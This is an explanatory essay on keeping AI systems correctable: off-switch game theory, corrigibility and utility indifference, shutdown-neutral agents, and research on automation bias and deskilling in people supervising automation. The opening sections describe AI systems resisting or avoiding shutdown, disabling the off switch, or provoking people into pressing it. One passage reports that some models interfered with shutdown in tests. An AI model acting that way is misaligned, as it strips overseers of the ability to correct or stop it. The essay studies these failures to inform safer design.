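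If a person approves everything the robot proposes, deferring to her is worth exactly as much as acting without asking, so the robot has no reason to disable the off switch or to preserve it. A nurse who accepts every recommendation would never give such a system a reason to resist her, but she would not be protecting anyone either.

### A robot that learns from the person's choices

In these versions of the game, the robot's beliefs about *U* are simply given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, had the robot form them from evidence. The person sends a message consisting of choices between pairs of options, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. From these the robot estimates her tastes, and then it decides whether to make a new recipe, stick with the old one or ask her. She is rational only within limits,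 and tends to mix up options that are close in value. The results depend on both parties:

| | Robot certain of her tastes | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | Deferring is as good as any other choice | Deferring is always best |
| Person sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | It depends on the numbers |

If asking a person has a drawback, such as taking up her time, a robot that is certain of her preferences will never defer to her, even if she never makes mistakes. This matters in a busy emergency department, where each question to a nurse takes her away from a patient.

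Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's tastes from 30 of her error-prone choices. The robot never deferred to her when it kept only a single best estimate of her tastes, as an ordinary neural network would, but it sometimes did when it used any of three methods that also tracked how uncertain the estimate was. They conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of their own uncertainty.

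The simulations illustrate the theorem more than they test it, because a robot with no uncertainty could not have behaved otherwise. Benavoli and colleagues also treat any failure to defer as disabling the off switch, but a system that acts without asking may still stop at once when somebody presses the button.

### When the system is wrong about what people value

The robot defers because it takes a command to stop as evidence that *U* is negative. This works only if it already considered a negative *U* possible. If a programming error leaves it sure that *U* lies between +5 and +10, it is still uncertain about the exact value, but it would conclude that any command to stop was the person's mistake, because it has ruled out the possibility that the action is harmful.

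Carey (2017) works through an example of this kind in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is an approach in which a system learns a person's goals while serving them. In the example, an action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, depending on a fact about her preferences that only she knows. A safe alternative is worth 1. In one case in ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the system calculates the action's two possible values as 2 and 54.

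She tells the faulty system to shut down, but it carries on because carrying on scores higher than stopping, whatever it infers about her preferences. The −50 case occurs 5% of the time, so she loses 2.5 on average from it. Since she can never gain more than 2, she would be better off without the system.

Carey then has the programmers hard-code the shutdown, so that the system obeys the command regardless of what it calculates. Now the human can ask for the safe alternative and shut the system down if it does something else. She gets 1 when the system works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But the fix fails if the system can find a route to its goal that avoids the point where the command takes effect.

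Carey wants a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify, attached to a system with no incentive to remove or avoid it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem holds under its assumptions, but people most need an off switch when an assumption about the system turns out to be false. Such a module is easy to supply for the triage adviser, because a button that clears the screen need not depend on the software that calculates the levels.

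The guarantee might not hold even without a programming error. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a system might not value learning in the way the game requires, and that even one that does might not be certain to learn what people really prefer.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a system which knows things the person doesn't may do best to avoid shutdown, even if she is perfectly rational. For example, the system may have seen a blood test that makes an odd-looking treatment the right one, but have no way to show it to the doctor. She would sensibly stop the treatment, so a system that foresaw this would do better not to ask her. Letting the two communicate never lowers the best result they can achieve together, but a limited channel can make the system defer less often than it would with no channel.

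*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which a system of this type will shut down when it should. A hospital could not guarantee two of these conditions: that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, and that the system knows everything she has observed.

### Corrigibility and utility indifference

Soares and colleagues wanted something that depends less on the system being right. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. At a minimum, it must tolerate being altered or turned off, not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repair its safety measures or report that they are broken, and preserve the programmers' control as it changes and when it builds other systems.

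They doubted that uncertainty about goals would be enough. Their example is a system that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. They also rejected penalties for deception, arguing that these give a system a reason to search for kinds of deception the penalties don't cover.

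One study considered a simplified problem in which the system has a shutdown button. A solution should meet five requirements: the system shuts down when somebody presses the button, has no incentive to prevent the press, has no incentive to cause it, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. Nayebi (2026) still defines corrigibility by these requirements.

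A system can be rewarded for shutting down, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the system, shutting down is worth 4, and there is an even chance that somebody will press the button. Its expected reward is 7. If it can give up 1 to guarantee that nobody presses the button, it gets 9, so it will do that. If the reward for shutting down is raised to 20, the system has an incentive to get the button pressed, and it may even do harm on purpose to frighten people into pressing it.

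Utility indifference, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, adjusts the reward so that the two cases always balance. Let *N* be the system's score for its normal goal and *S* its score for shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the system receives *N*. If somebody does, it receives *S* plus a correction, which depends on the action *a* it took beforehand:

*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | not pressed, *a*] − E[*S* | pressed, *a*]

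The correction compensates the system for whatever it would have expected to achieve by staying on. The system shuts down when somebody presses the button, and it will not give up anything, however small, to make a press more or less likely.

Soares and colleagues found two faults in this, one of which concerns successors. If the system is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site, it will not do even the little extra work needed to make the machines obey the shutdown button, because the correction cancels any loss it would suffer from failing to shut down fully.

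The other fault is that the system behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches the toss, its expected score is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, and because the system counts only those cases, it values this plan at 10. It would arrange its own shutdown after any bad news, and if it couldn't reach the button, it might do something destructive to make people press it.

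Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the fault with the coin, but they considered the fault with successors harder to fix because compensation is central to the method. Carey found another weakness in a simple version that compensates the system only once it reaches the point where the button works. The system will avoid that point if doing so brings even a tiny gain.

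It also matters what shutting down involves. If a system is putting up a building, stopping every crane at once might hurt the people below. A milder case is switching off a triage adviser when there is no fallback.

### Thornley's theorem and indifference to time

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for a system that shuts down when somebody presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. According to Thorstad, Thornley's 2024 theorem shows how hard it is to combine these properties. A system that meets six conditions will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed.

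Five of the conditions are mostly familiar requirements of consistent choice. For example, a system that prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* must also prefer *A* to *C*. The sixth is that the system cares only about what follows from its actions, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad disputes this condition with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. A system could likewise prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. He adds that a request to stop is also a warning, which should make the system judge carrying on less favourably.

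The second reply repeats the reasoning of the off-switch game, and Carey's faulty system shows how that reasoning can fail. The first reply is stronger, but it assumes that developers can make a system reliably care about requests, which is a large part of what they are trying to achieve.

Thornley's own proposal is to remove the system's preferences about how long it runs. It may prefer one outcome to another only if it stays on for the same length of time in both. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained software agents on this principle to collect coins in a small grid. An agent could delay its own shutdown by moving onto a button. They scored how evenly each agent spread its choices over the possible running times *l*:

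neutrality = −Σ Pr(*l*) · log₂ Pr(*l*)

With two possible times, an agent that always picks the same one scores 0, and an agent that picks each half the time scores 1. A second score measured the share of the available coins that the agent collected, given how long it ran. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both scores.

Thorstad objects that neutral agents miss coins they could have collected. In one of his examples, an agent can run for two steps, or for five if it presses a button, and can collect more coins in the longer run. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. A neutral one presses it only half the time, and would do the same if the extra steps brought a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. It would be serious for an autonomous system on a long project but small for an adviser, because a recommendation for one patient is no better if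 the adviser is still on tomorrow.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines some of these ideas. It adds a shutdown command to the person's message in the signalling game and requires the system's preferences among ordinary actions to be independent of its preferences about being on or off.

### What developers ask of their models

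Developers of large language models have mostly written down the behaviour they want and trained their models towards it, without waiting for a mathematical solution. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks a model not to undermine the ability of those legitimately responsible for it to correct, retrain or shut it down. The model may voice disagreement and decline to take part in something it finds wrong, but it may not resist through deception, sabotage or escape. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec bars models from pursuing self-preservation or the evasion of shutdown as goals in their own right.

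Under the constitution, the model should keep this priority even when it is confident in its own judgement. This is closer to Soares and colleagues than to the off-switch game, in which a confident robot stops deferring. The choice makes sense if developers fear errors like the one in Carey's example, which leave a system confident but wrong.

A written instruction to allow shutdown does not guarantee that a system will comply. Financial Express reported in September 2026 that some models had interfered with shutdown in controlled tests. An adviser that can only make recommendations has fewer ways to interfere, but one that plans ahead could still choose its advice to keep users from disabling it.

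## Complacency and automation bias in people who supervise machines

An off switch protects nobody if no one notices a reason to press it, even if the switch works perfectly and the system does nothing to resist it. Much of the early research on how well people notice problems comes from aviation, where pilots had come to supervise computers that did much of the monitoring of engines and instruments.

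A person can show automation complacency without automation bias, or the reverse. Complacency concerns what people check. Suppose a computer monitors an aircraft's fuel pumps, and the pilot, busy on the radio, stops glancing at the pump gauges. The pilot is complacent even if the pumps run perfectly all day. Automation bias concerns what people decide. Suppose the computer reports a fire in the left engine, while the gauges show a normal left engine and an overheating right one. A pilot who reads the gauges and shuts down the left engine anyway shows automation bias.

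Researchers sort the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not report it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction. The triage adviser shows a level for every patient, so it mostly leads to errors of commission. A sepsis alarm can cause both, because staff may also assume that a patient is well when the alarm does not sound.

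### Automation that never changes

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Their 40 participants completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a PC. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

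For some participants, the automated routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with variable automation. Some of the constant automation was consistently poor, so predictability may be enough to make people stop watching a machine, even when it performs badly.

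When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. They were able to see the failures, but missed them when they had other work to do. A triage nurse has other work to do for most of her shift, and her software behaves the same way for months. Still, a two-hour simulation is weak evidence of what a nurse does after a year, when she may have seen a patient come to harm.

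### Silent failures and wrong instructions

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people with and without an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Over the eight flights, 100 events tested their responses.

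Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events, and on six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Without the aid |
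|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which it was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which it was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" is what the other figures in its column imply. On the silent events, any response counted as noticing.)

On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to report, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. Students with the aid still did better overall, because they handled about 11 more events correctly when the aid was right and about six fewer when it failed.

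Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the errors as cause for alarm about cockpit design. That makes sense if the events an aid gets wrong are serious, such as a fire, but the experiment counted all events equally.

The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, so ignorance of its limits cannot explain their errors. On average, they believed that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure for both was 94%. Students who felt that they could leave the gauges and map to the aid made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and about 0.6 for commissions. But they reported this after the flights, and may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

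### Attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. Checking an automated task usually reveals nothing, because the machine has handled it, so busy people shift their attention to the tasks they must do themselves. This fits the 1993 result, in which people missed failures only when they had other work. Attention can also explain automation bias. People who already have an answer on the screen may stop looking for contrary evidence, or may look at it without taking it in.

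On this account, the aid freed the students' attention for other tasks, so they should have steered better, but their steering did not improve significantly. They also found the work as difficult as the students without an aid did. Perhaps the steering score was too crude to show a gain, or perhaps the students didn't use the attention they saved for anything in particular.

According to the review, complacency and automation bias both occur in experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and training or instructions do not prevent it. Hiring experienced nurses therefore does not by itself protect against either problem. A nurse with triage experience may be better at recognising a sick patient, but from working with a reliable triage adviser she mostly learns that checking it turns up nothing.

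People may not know how little they checked. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots used to computerised cockpits fly airline-type scenarios, and the pilots tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had never appeared. A nurse who is asked after an accident whether she looked at the blood pressure may sincerely give the wrong answer.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time, and past some point it is better to stop. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches, and *c* the cost of a check. A person who accepts the output unchecked expects to lose *p·L*. One who checks it pays *c* and still misses some errors, so she expects to lose

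*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*

The second amount is smaller, and checking therefore pays, only if

*p·d·L* > *c*

Say a check takes two minutes of a nurse's time and finds 80% of errors, and an uncaught error is as bad as losing 100 minutes. Then *d* = 0.8, *L* = 100 and *c* = 2, and checking stops paying when the adviser's error rate falls below 2.5%:

| Adviser's error rate | Expected loss prevented by a check | Gain after the cost of checking |
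|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | +6 |
| 5% | 4 | +2 |
| 2.5% | 2 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.8 | −1.2 |

The threshold changes a lot when any one of the other numbers changes. If an uncaught error wastes 1,000 minutes, checking is worthwhile at error rates above 0.25%. If the nurse finds only 40% of errors, perhaps because her own skill has faded, checking is worthwhile only above 5%. Checks can also lead her to reject correct outputs. If she rejects 2% of them and loses 100 minutes each time, the threshold rises to about 4.9%.

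An average error rate can hide cases that deserve a check. An AI adviser might err on 1% of all patients but on 6% of those over 80 with vague complaints. A nurse who knew this would check only that group and save most of the time she would spend checking everyone. Without that knowledge, she has no good way to choose which patients to check.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite models in which people's reliance on a system depends on how accurate they think it is, how accurate they think they are, and what is at stake. In Skitka's experiment, the students estimated the aid's error rate at about three times its actual value, which should have made them check more. They may have checked so little because their reward was course credit, which gave them almost nothing to lose.

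### Whether complacency is a fault

A missed failure does not show that an operator did anything wrong if a reasonable person would sometimes stop checking. In a related point quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect a signal. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, describes a stricter test that some critics propose, under which an observer is complacent only if she checks something less often than is optimal. To apply this test, researchers would first have to work out the optimal rate, which is very hard.

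In Skitka's experiment, a gauge that went into the red returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. A student who looked at it every 20 seconds would miss half of those events, yet she would be monitoring as well as possible if her other tasks kept her from looking more often.

The results of the students without an aid are some evidence against this defence. They had the same gauges and joystick, and missed only 3% of the events that the aid failed to announce to the other group. So the students with the aid could have checked the gauges more often. But they had less reason to, since the aid announced 94% of events. The experiment shows that the aid changed their behaviour, but doesn't show whether the change was unreasonable.

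*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to settle the matter by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention and calculating which has the lowest. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty, but they became more efficient over time, which one would not expect if growing complacency had caused their poor monitoring. Oddly, the best strategy in this model does not depend on the automation's reliability, which matters a great deal in the checking calculation. Whether someone counts as complacent can therefore depend on how a researcher models the penalties.

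Calling someone complacent need not imply blame. A nurse may check too little to catch the adviser's failures because her department gives her 90 seconds per patient. The department would do better to give her more time or fewer patients than to tell her to be more vigilant, which would not help much.

### A nurse's choice and a hospital's interest

A level of checking that suits each nurse can still be bad for the hospital, partly because she does not bear the whole loss from an error. If an uncaught error does 100 units of harm but feels like 40 to her, she will stop checking once the error rate falls below 6.25%, while the hospital would want her to continue until it falls below 2.5%. This can happen even if she is not selfish, because she can see the patients waiting but may never hear what happened to the one she sent to the wrong queue.

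Adding a second checker can make each person's check seem less worthwhile. If a colleague has already checked and found 80% of the errors, another equally good check prevents a loss of only 16*p*, so it is worthwhile only when the adviser errs more than 12.5% of the time. If each of two nurses assumes that the other has checked, neither will check when the adviser errs 10% of the time, although either would have if working alone.

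Checks also produce information that benefits other people. Suppose an adviser's error rate rises from 1% to 6% after a software update, adding 500 errors over 10,000 patients. Nurses who had good reason to stop checking at 1% have no way to discover that they should start again. If the hospital had staff check one in 20 of those cases at random, they would expect to find about 24 errors in 500 checks, compared with about four at the old rate. At that old rate, no single check would be worth two minutes to the nurse who made it.

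*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a deployed sepsis model that deteriorated without staff detecting it in routine use. An external evaluation gave the model an area under the curve of 0.63, meaning that it would rank a random patient with sepsis as a greater risk than a random patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A nurse who can tell when an alarm makes no sense for her patient still cannot see a pattern spread across thousands of patients.

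Ibrahim and colleagues warn that when many hospitals use the same product, shared weaknesses and shared habits of overreliance can turn one fault into widespread disruption.

*Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) presents an economic model of a more general version of this problem, in which people can process only a limited amount of information and must choose which contingencies to plan for. People are unprepared for an event when it is improbable, when the right response to it has little to do with what works in normal times, and when preparing is worth more to each person if others prepare too. The failure of a good triage adviser plausibly meets all of these conditions. It is rare, sorting patients unaided is a different job from confirming levels on a screen, and one nurse who is ready cannot do much if her colleagues are not.

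### Recruiters with good and bad AI

The checking calculation implies that a better adviser could lead to worse decisions if it improves just enough for people to stop checking. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua modeled this and tested the model on professional recruiters.

In the model, a recruiter must decide whether a candidate is good. She can rely on the AI's signal, or she can investigate and learn the right answer for certain. A correct decision is worth 1, and investigating subtracts *C*. She investigates only if her chance of being wrong otherwise is greater than *C*, which is the checking rule with *d* and *L* both set to 1. If *C* is 0.1 and the AI leaves a 20% chance of error on every candidate, she investigates them all and makes no mistakes. If the AI leaves only a 5% chance, she investigates nobody and gets 5% wrong.

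The better AI has made her decisions less accurate but left her better off, since she now gets 0.95 per candidate on average instead of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Whether this is a failure depends on whether her employer values her effort as she does, as in the earlier conflict between the nurse and the hospital.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job and judge the candidates by their mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured adults' mathematical skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned the recruiters to a near-perfect AI, a good one, a worse one or none, and told them which kind they had. The three AIs were about 99%, 85% and 75% accurate, according to the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*.

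Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters with the worse AI spent more time on each application, were less likely to automatically select the AI's choice, and judged candidates more accurately than those with the good AI. Recruiters with the worse AI also improved as they went along. These effects came from the more experienced recruiters, who could add something to a weak AI's advice but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when the AI was very good.

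Recruiters were only slightly more accurate with the worse AI than with the good one. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that they were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the good one, though he had to assume a particular statistical method to get these figures. He adds that the difference was clearer on a measure weighted by the recruiters' confidence, though it only just reached statistical significance. The descriptions of the two AIs also differed in several words. For example, recruiters read that one had performed "very well" and the other "well", so the wording may have affected them more than the AIs' accuracy did.

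Collins's figures are also hard to reconcile with the idea that recruiters "fell asleep" and accepted whatever the AI recommended. Recruiters who accepted everything from the good AI would have scored about 85%. To score 74.4%, they must have rejected at least one in eight of its correct recommendations. They may well have put in less effort, as Dell'Acqua found, but they lost accuracy by overruling the AI when it was right. Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

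### When the AI's advice is wrong

Experiments that deliberately supply wrong advice measure automation bias more directly. Ethan Mollick describes one with management consultants at Boston Consulting Group, in which the organisers chose a task that the AI would fail because it combined a tricky statistical issue with misleading data. Consultants working alone got the right answer 84% of the time, while those using the AI did so only 60% to 70% of the time. The experiment did not measure how often consultants meet tasks that the AI gets wrong.

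The medical evidence is similar. Sánchez reports that accuracy fell sharply among people reading medical images when the AI made incorrect suggestions or missed a cancer, so people seem to make errors of both commission and omission. In another trial, wrong advice from a language model misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy. Sánchez classes these results as "signals", meaning findings that rest on a single study or a limited design, and does not think they establish how large or lasting the effect is.

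A large Swedish trial of breast screening suggests that automation bias need not cancel the benefits of a good system. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading of their scans or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that staff found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and that AI support reduced their reading workload by 44%. Cancers that caused symptoms between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. They should have been more common if staff had become careless about cancers that the AI missed. The readers may still have followed the AI into some errors, but it evidently helped them avoid at least as many.

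Evidence from outside trials is patchier. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to identify which of 1,339 reported AI incidents from 2015 to 2025 involved people relying on a system without adequate checking. The number of such incidents rose as AI use spread, and they made up a sustained share of the total. Incident reports cannot provide a rate, because nobody counts the times unchecked advice was right.

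### Attempts to make people check

Skitka ran a second experiment to see what would help. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. Each person or pair received one of three kinds of training. One group was told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and another was told that they must. The third group also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them.

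| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 |
| You must verify | 3.31 |
| You must verify, plus an explanation of the two errors | 2.59 |

Only the third kind made a statistically clear difference. It cut errors of commission by about a third but had no effect on errors of omission. This fits the 2010 review's conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias, if "prevent" means "eliminate" rather than "reduce". It makes sense that wrong instructions were easier to guard against, because an instruction gives a person something to check, whereas when the aid is silent she has to remember to look unprompted.

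Half of the students saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction, but it made no difference. A warning that appears every time doesn't show which instructions are wrong, and people can learn to ignore it.

Working in pairs did not help either. The second student was meant to help with monitoring but also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do, so both students had other demands on their attention. Earlier research on social loafing, the tendency to try less hard in a group, had given Skitka reason to expect trouble. In a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. A hospital that adds a second reviewer may get much less protection than it expects unless that person works independently and has enough time for the review.

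Mosier and colleagues made some of their pilots accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the researchers had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. These pilots may have been more conscientious to begin with, in which case a manager could not get the same effect by telling staff they will answer for their mistakes.

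Ibrahim and colleagues discuss studies in which people relied on AI differently when the screen showed how certain the system was, or when the design added friction (extra steps before a user can accept an output). The HBS AI Institute suggests marking borderline cases as uncertain and having people engage with a case before they see the recommendation. In triage, the nurse could enter her own level before seeing the software's. She would have to form a view, and the hospital would get a record of how often the two disagree. But she would also have to do the full assessment for every patient, which would lose much of the time the software saves.

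The effect of explanations is harder to judge. A reason such as "low risk because blood pressure is normal" can expose an error if the nurse has just measured a dangerously low blood pressure. But a reason that cites only true facts may make a wrong risk level more convincing.

### Experts who ignore good advice

People can also rely on automation too little, which Parasuraman and Riley called disuse in 1997, using misuse for relying on it too much. The trial in which GPT-4 alone easily outscored the physicians using it looks like a case of disuse. Sánchez reports that physicians without the model scored only two points lower than those with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The scores alone do not show whether the physicians with access rejected the model's advice or failed to ask it the right questions.

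Discouraging people from following wrong instructions can lead them to reject more correct ones. In Skitka's second experiment, people given the most effective training made 1.25 fewer errors of commission per session than those given the least effective. In a task like her first one, with 88 correct instructions, rejecting just two more of them would cancel that gain. The trade is still worthwhile if following a wrong instruction is the more dangerous mistake.

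Override rates don't show whether a person is accepting wrong advice or rejecting correct advice. Suppose an adviser is wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients, and two nurses each override it 50 times. One overrides exactly the 50 errors. The other overrides at random, so she corrects two or three errors and replaces about 47 correct outputs with wrong ones. The hospital could have experts review past cases. It could also test both nurses on simulated patients for whom it knows the right answer, with the adviser right about most of them and wrong about a few. If the adviser were wrong about all of them, a nurse who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

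## What happens to skill when the adviser does the work

A nurse who checks every recommendation will still miss errors if she has forgotten how to recognise them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to erode this kind of skill. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they can and leave people the rest, often the rare and difficult cases. Operators no longer do the routine work that kept them in practice, and they must also do the tiring job of monitoring the machine. Bainbridge concluded that they need more training than before.

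Suppose a triage nurse used to sort 40 patients a shift, one of whom was hard to place. Sorting the other 39 taught her what an ordinary fever or a harmless chest pain looks like, which helped her notice unusual cases. If she now confirms urgency levels that an AI adviser has assigned, she still gets the hard case but has had much less practice for it.

### Losing a skill, never gaining it and learning it wrongly

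Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, distinguishes deskilling, the loss of an existing skill, from never-skilling and mis-skilling. In never-skilling, the skill never forms, which could happen to a nurse who has only ever worked with the software. In mis-skilling, a clinician absorbs the system's mistakes into her own reasoning. If the software underrates chest pain in women, a nurse who learns from it may come to think such pain is rarely urgent, and she will still think so when the software is off.

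A hospital would need different tests for deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling. It can detect deskilling by comparing a nurse's unaided performance with her earlier results. A nurse who never had the skill has no earlier results, so to detect never-skilling the hospital would have to compare her with colleagues who trained without the software. Mis-skilling would show up as unaided errors that resemble the software's errors. Researchers have mostly studied deskilling and never-skilling.

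Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) expect AI advisers to erode skill more than older automation such as autopilots, because advisers take over judgement. Their paper, *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, reviews research showing that skills which depend on thinking fade more than physical ones. It describes a study by Casner and others of pilots who had learned to fly by hand and then spent most of their careers using high levels of automation. The pilots were rusty at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft, but could still do both. They did much worse at keeping track of where the aircraft was, remembering what came next and recognising failed instruments.

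They also suspect that people will not notice their skills declining. A surgeon who operates successfully every week with an AI assistant has no occasion to find out how she would manage without it, so she may not realize she is out of practice, as she would after a year away from operating. These were predictions, since in 2024 they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skill.

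### Colonoscopy in Poland

Evidence from ordinary medical practice came a year later. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

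Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of a patient's examination determined whether the software was on. They compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after its arrival, to allow for doctors getting used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

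| | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection of adenomas fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who regularly use the software become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on.

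The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. The doctors found six cancers before and eight after. So there is no sign that they missed more of the worst growths, but such growths are too rare for the study to rule that out.

### What a before-and-after comparison leaves open

A comparison of two periods cannot separate the effect of the software from the effects of anything else that changed between them. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that busier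 doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. The extra patients may also have been less likely to have adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred.

The last row of the table adds to the doubt. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier, though this difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about 8 points. If the software had raised the rate by that much here, and nothing else had changed, the rate with it on would have been around 36%, not 25.3%.

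The Polish figures fit two explanations. Something else, such as a change in the mix of patients, may have lowered all the results after the software arrived. Alternatively, Budzyń and colleagues propose that the trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI. Doctors in those trials also switched between working with and without AI, so their unaided performance may have fallen too, making the software look better by comparison.

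The study took place inside a randomised trial, and its random dates allow a comparison of results with the software on and off during the same months. But we can't tell from this comparison how regular use affected the doctors, because all of them had already used the software. The researchers would have needed to compare them with doctors at similar centres that went without the software over the same winter. If detection had fallen there too, the software could hardly have been the cause.

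The five women among the 19 doctors also account for most of the fall. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall figure would have been about 26%. Part of their fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same possibility for the centres that started with the highest rates.

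Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The result is the same for a patient examined without AI, but a doctor can probably correct a habit more quickly than she can relearn a skill.

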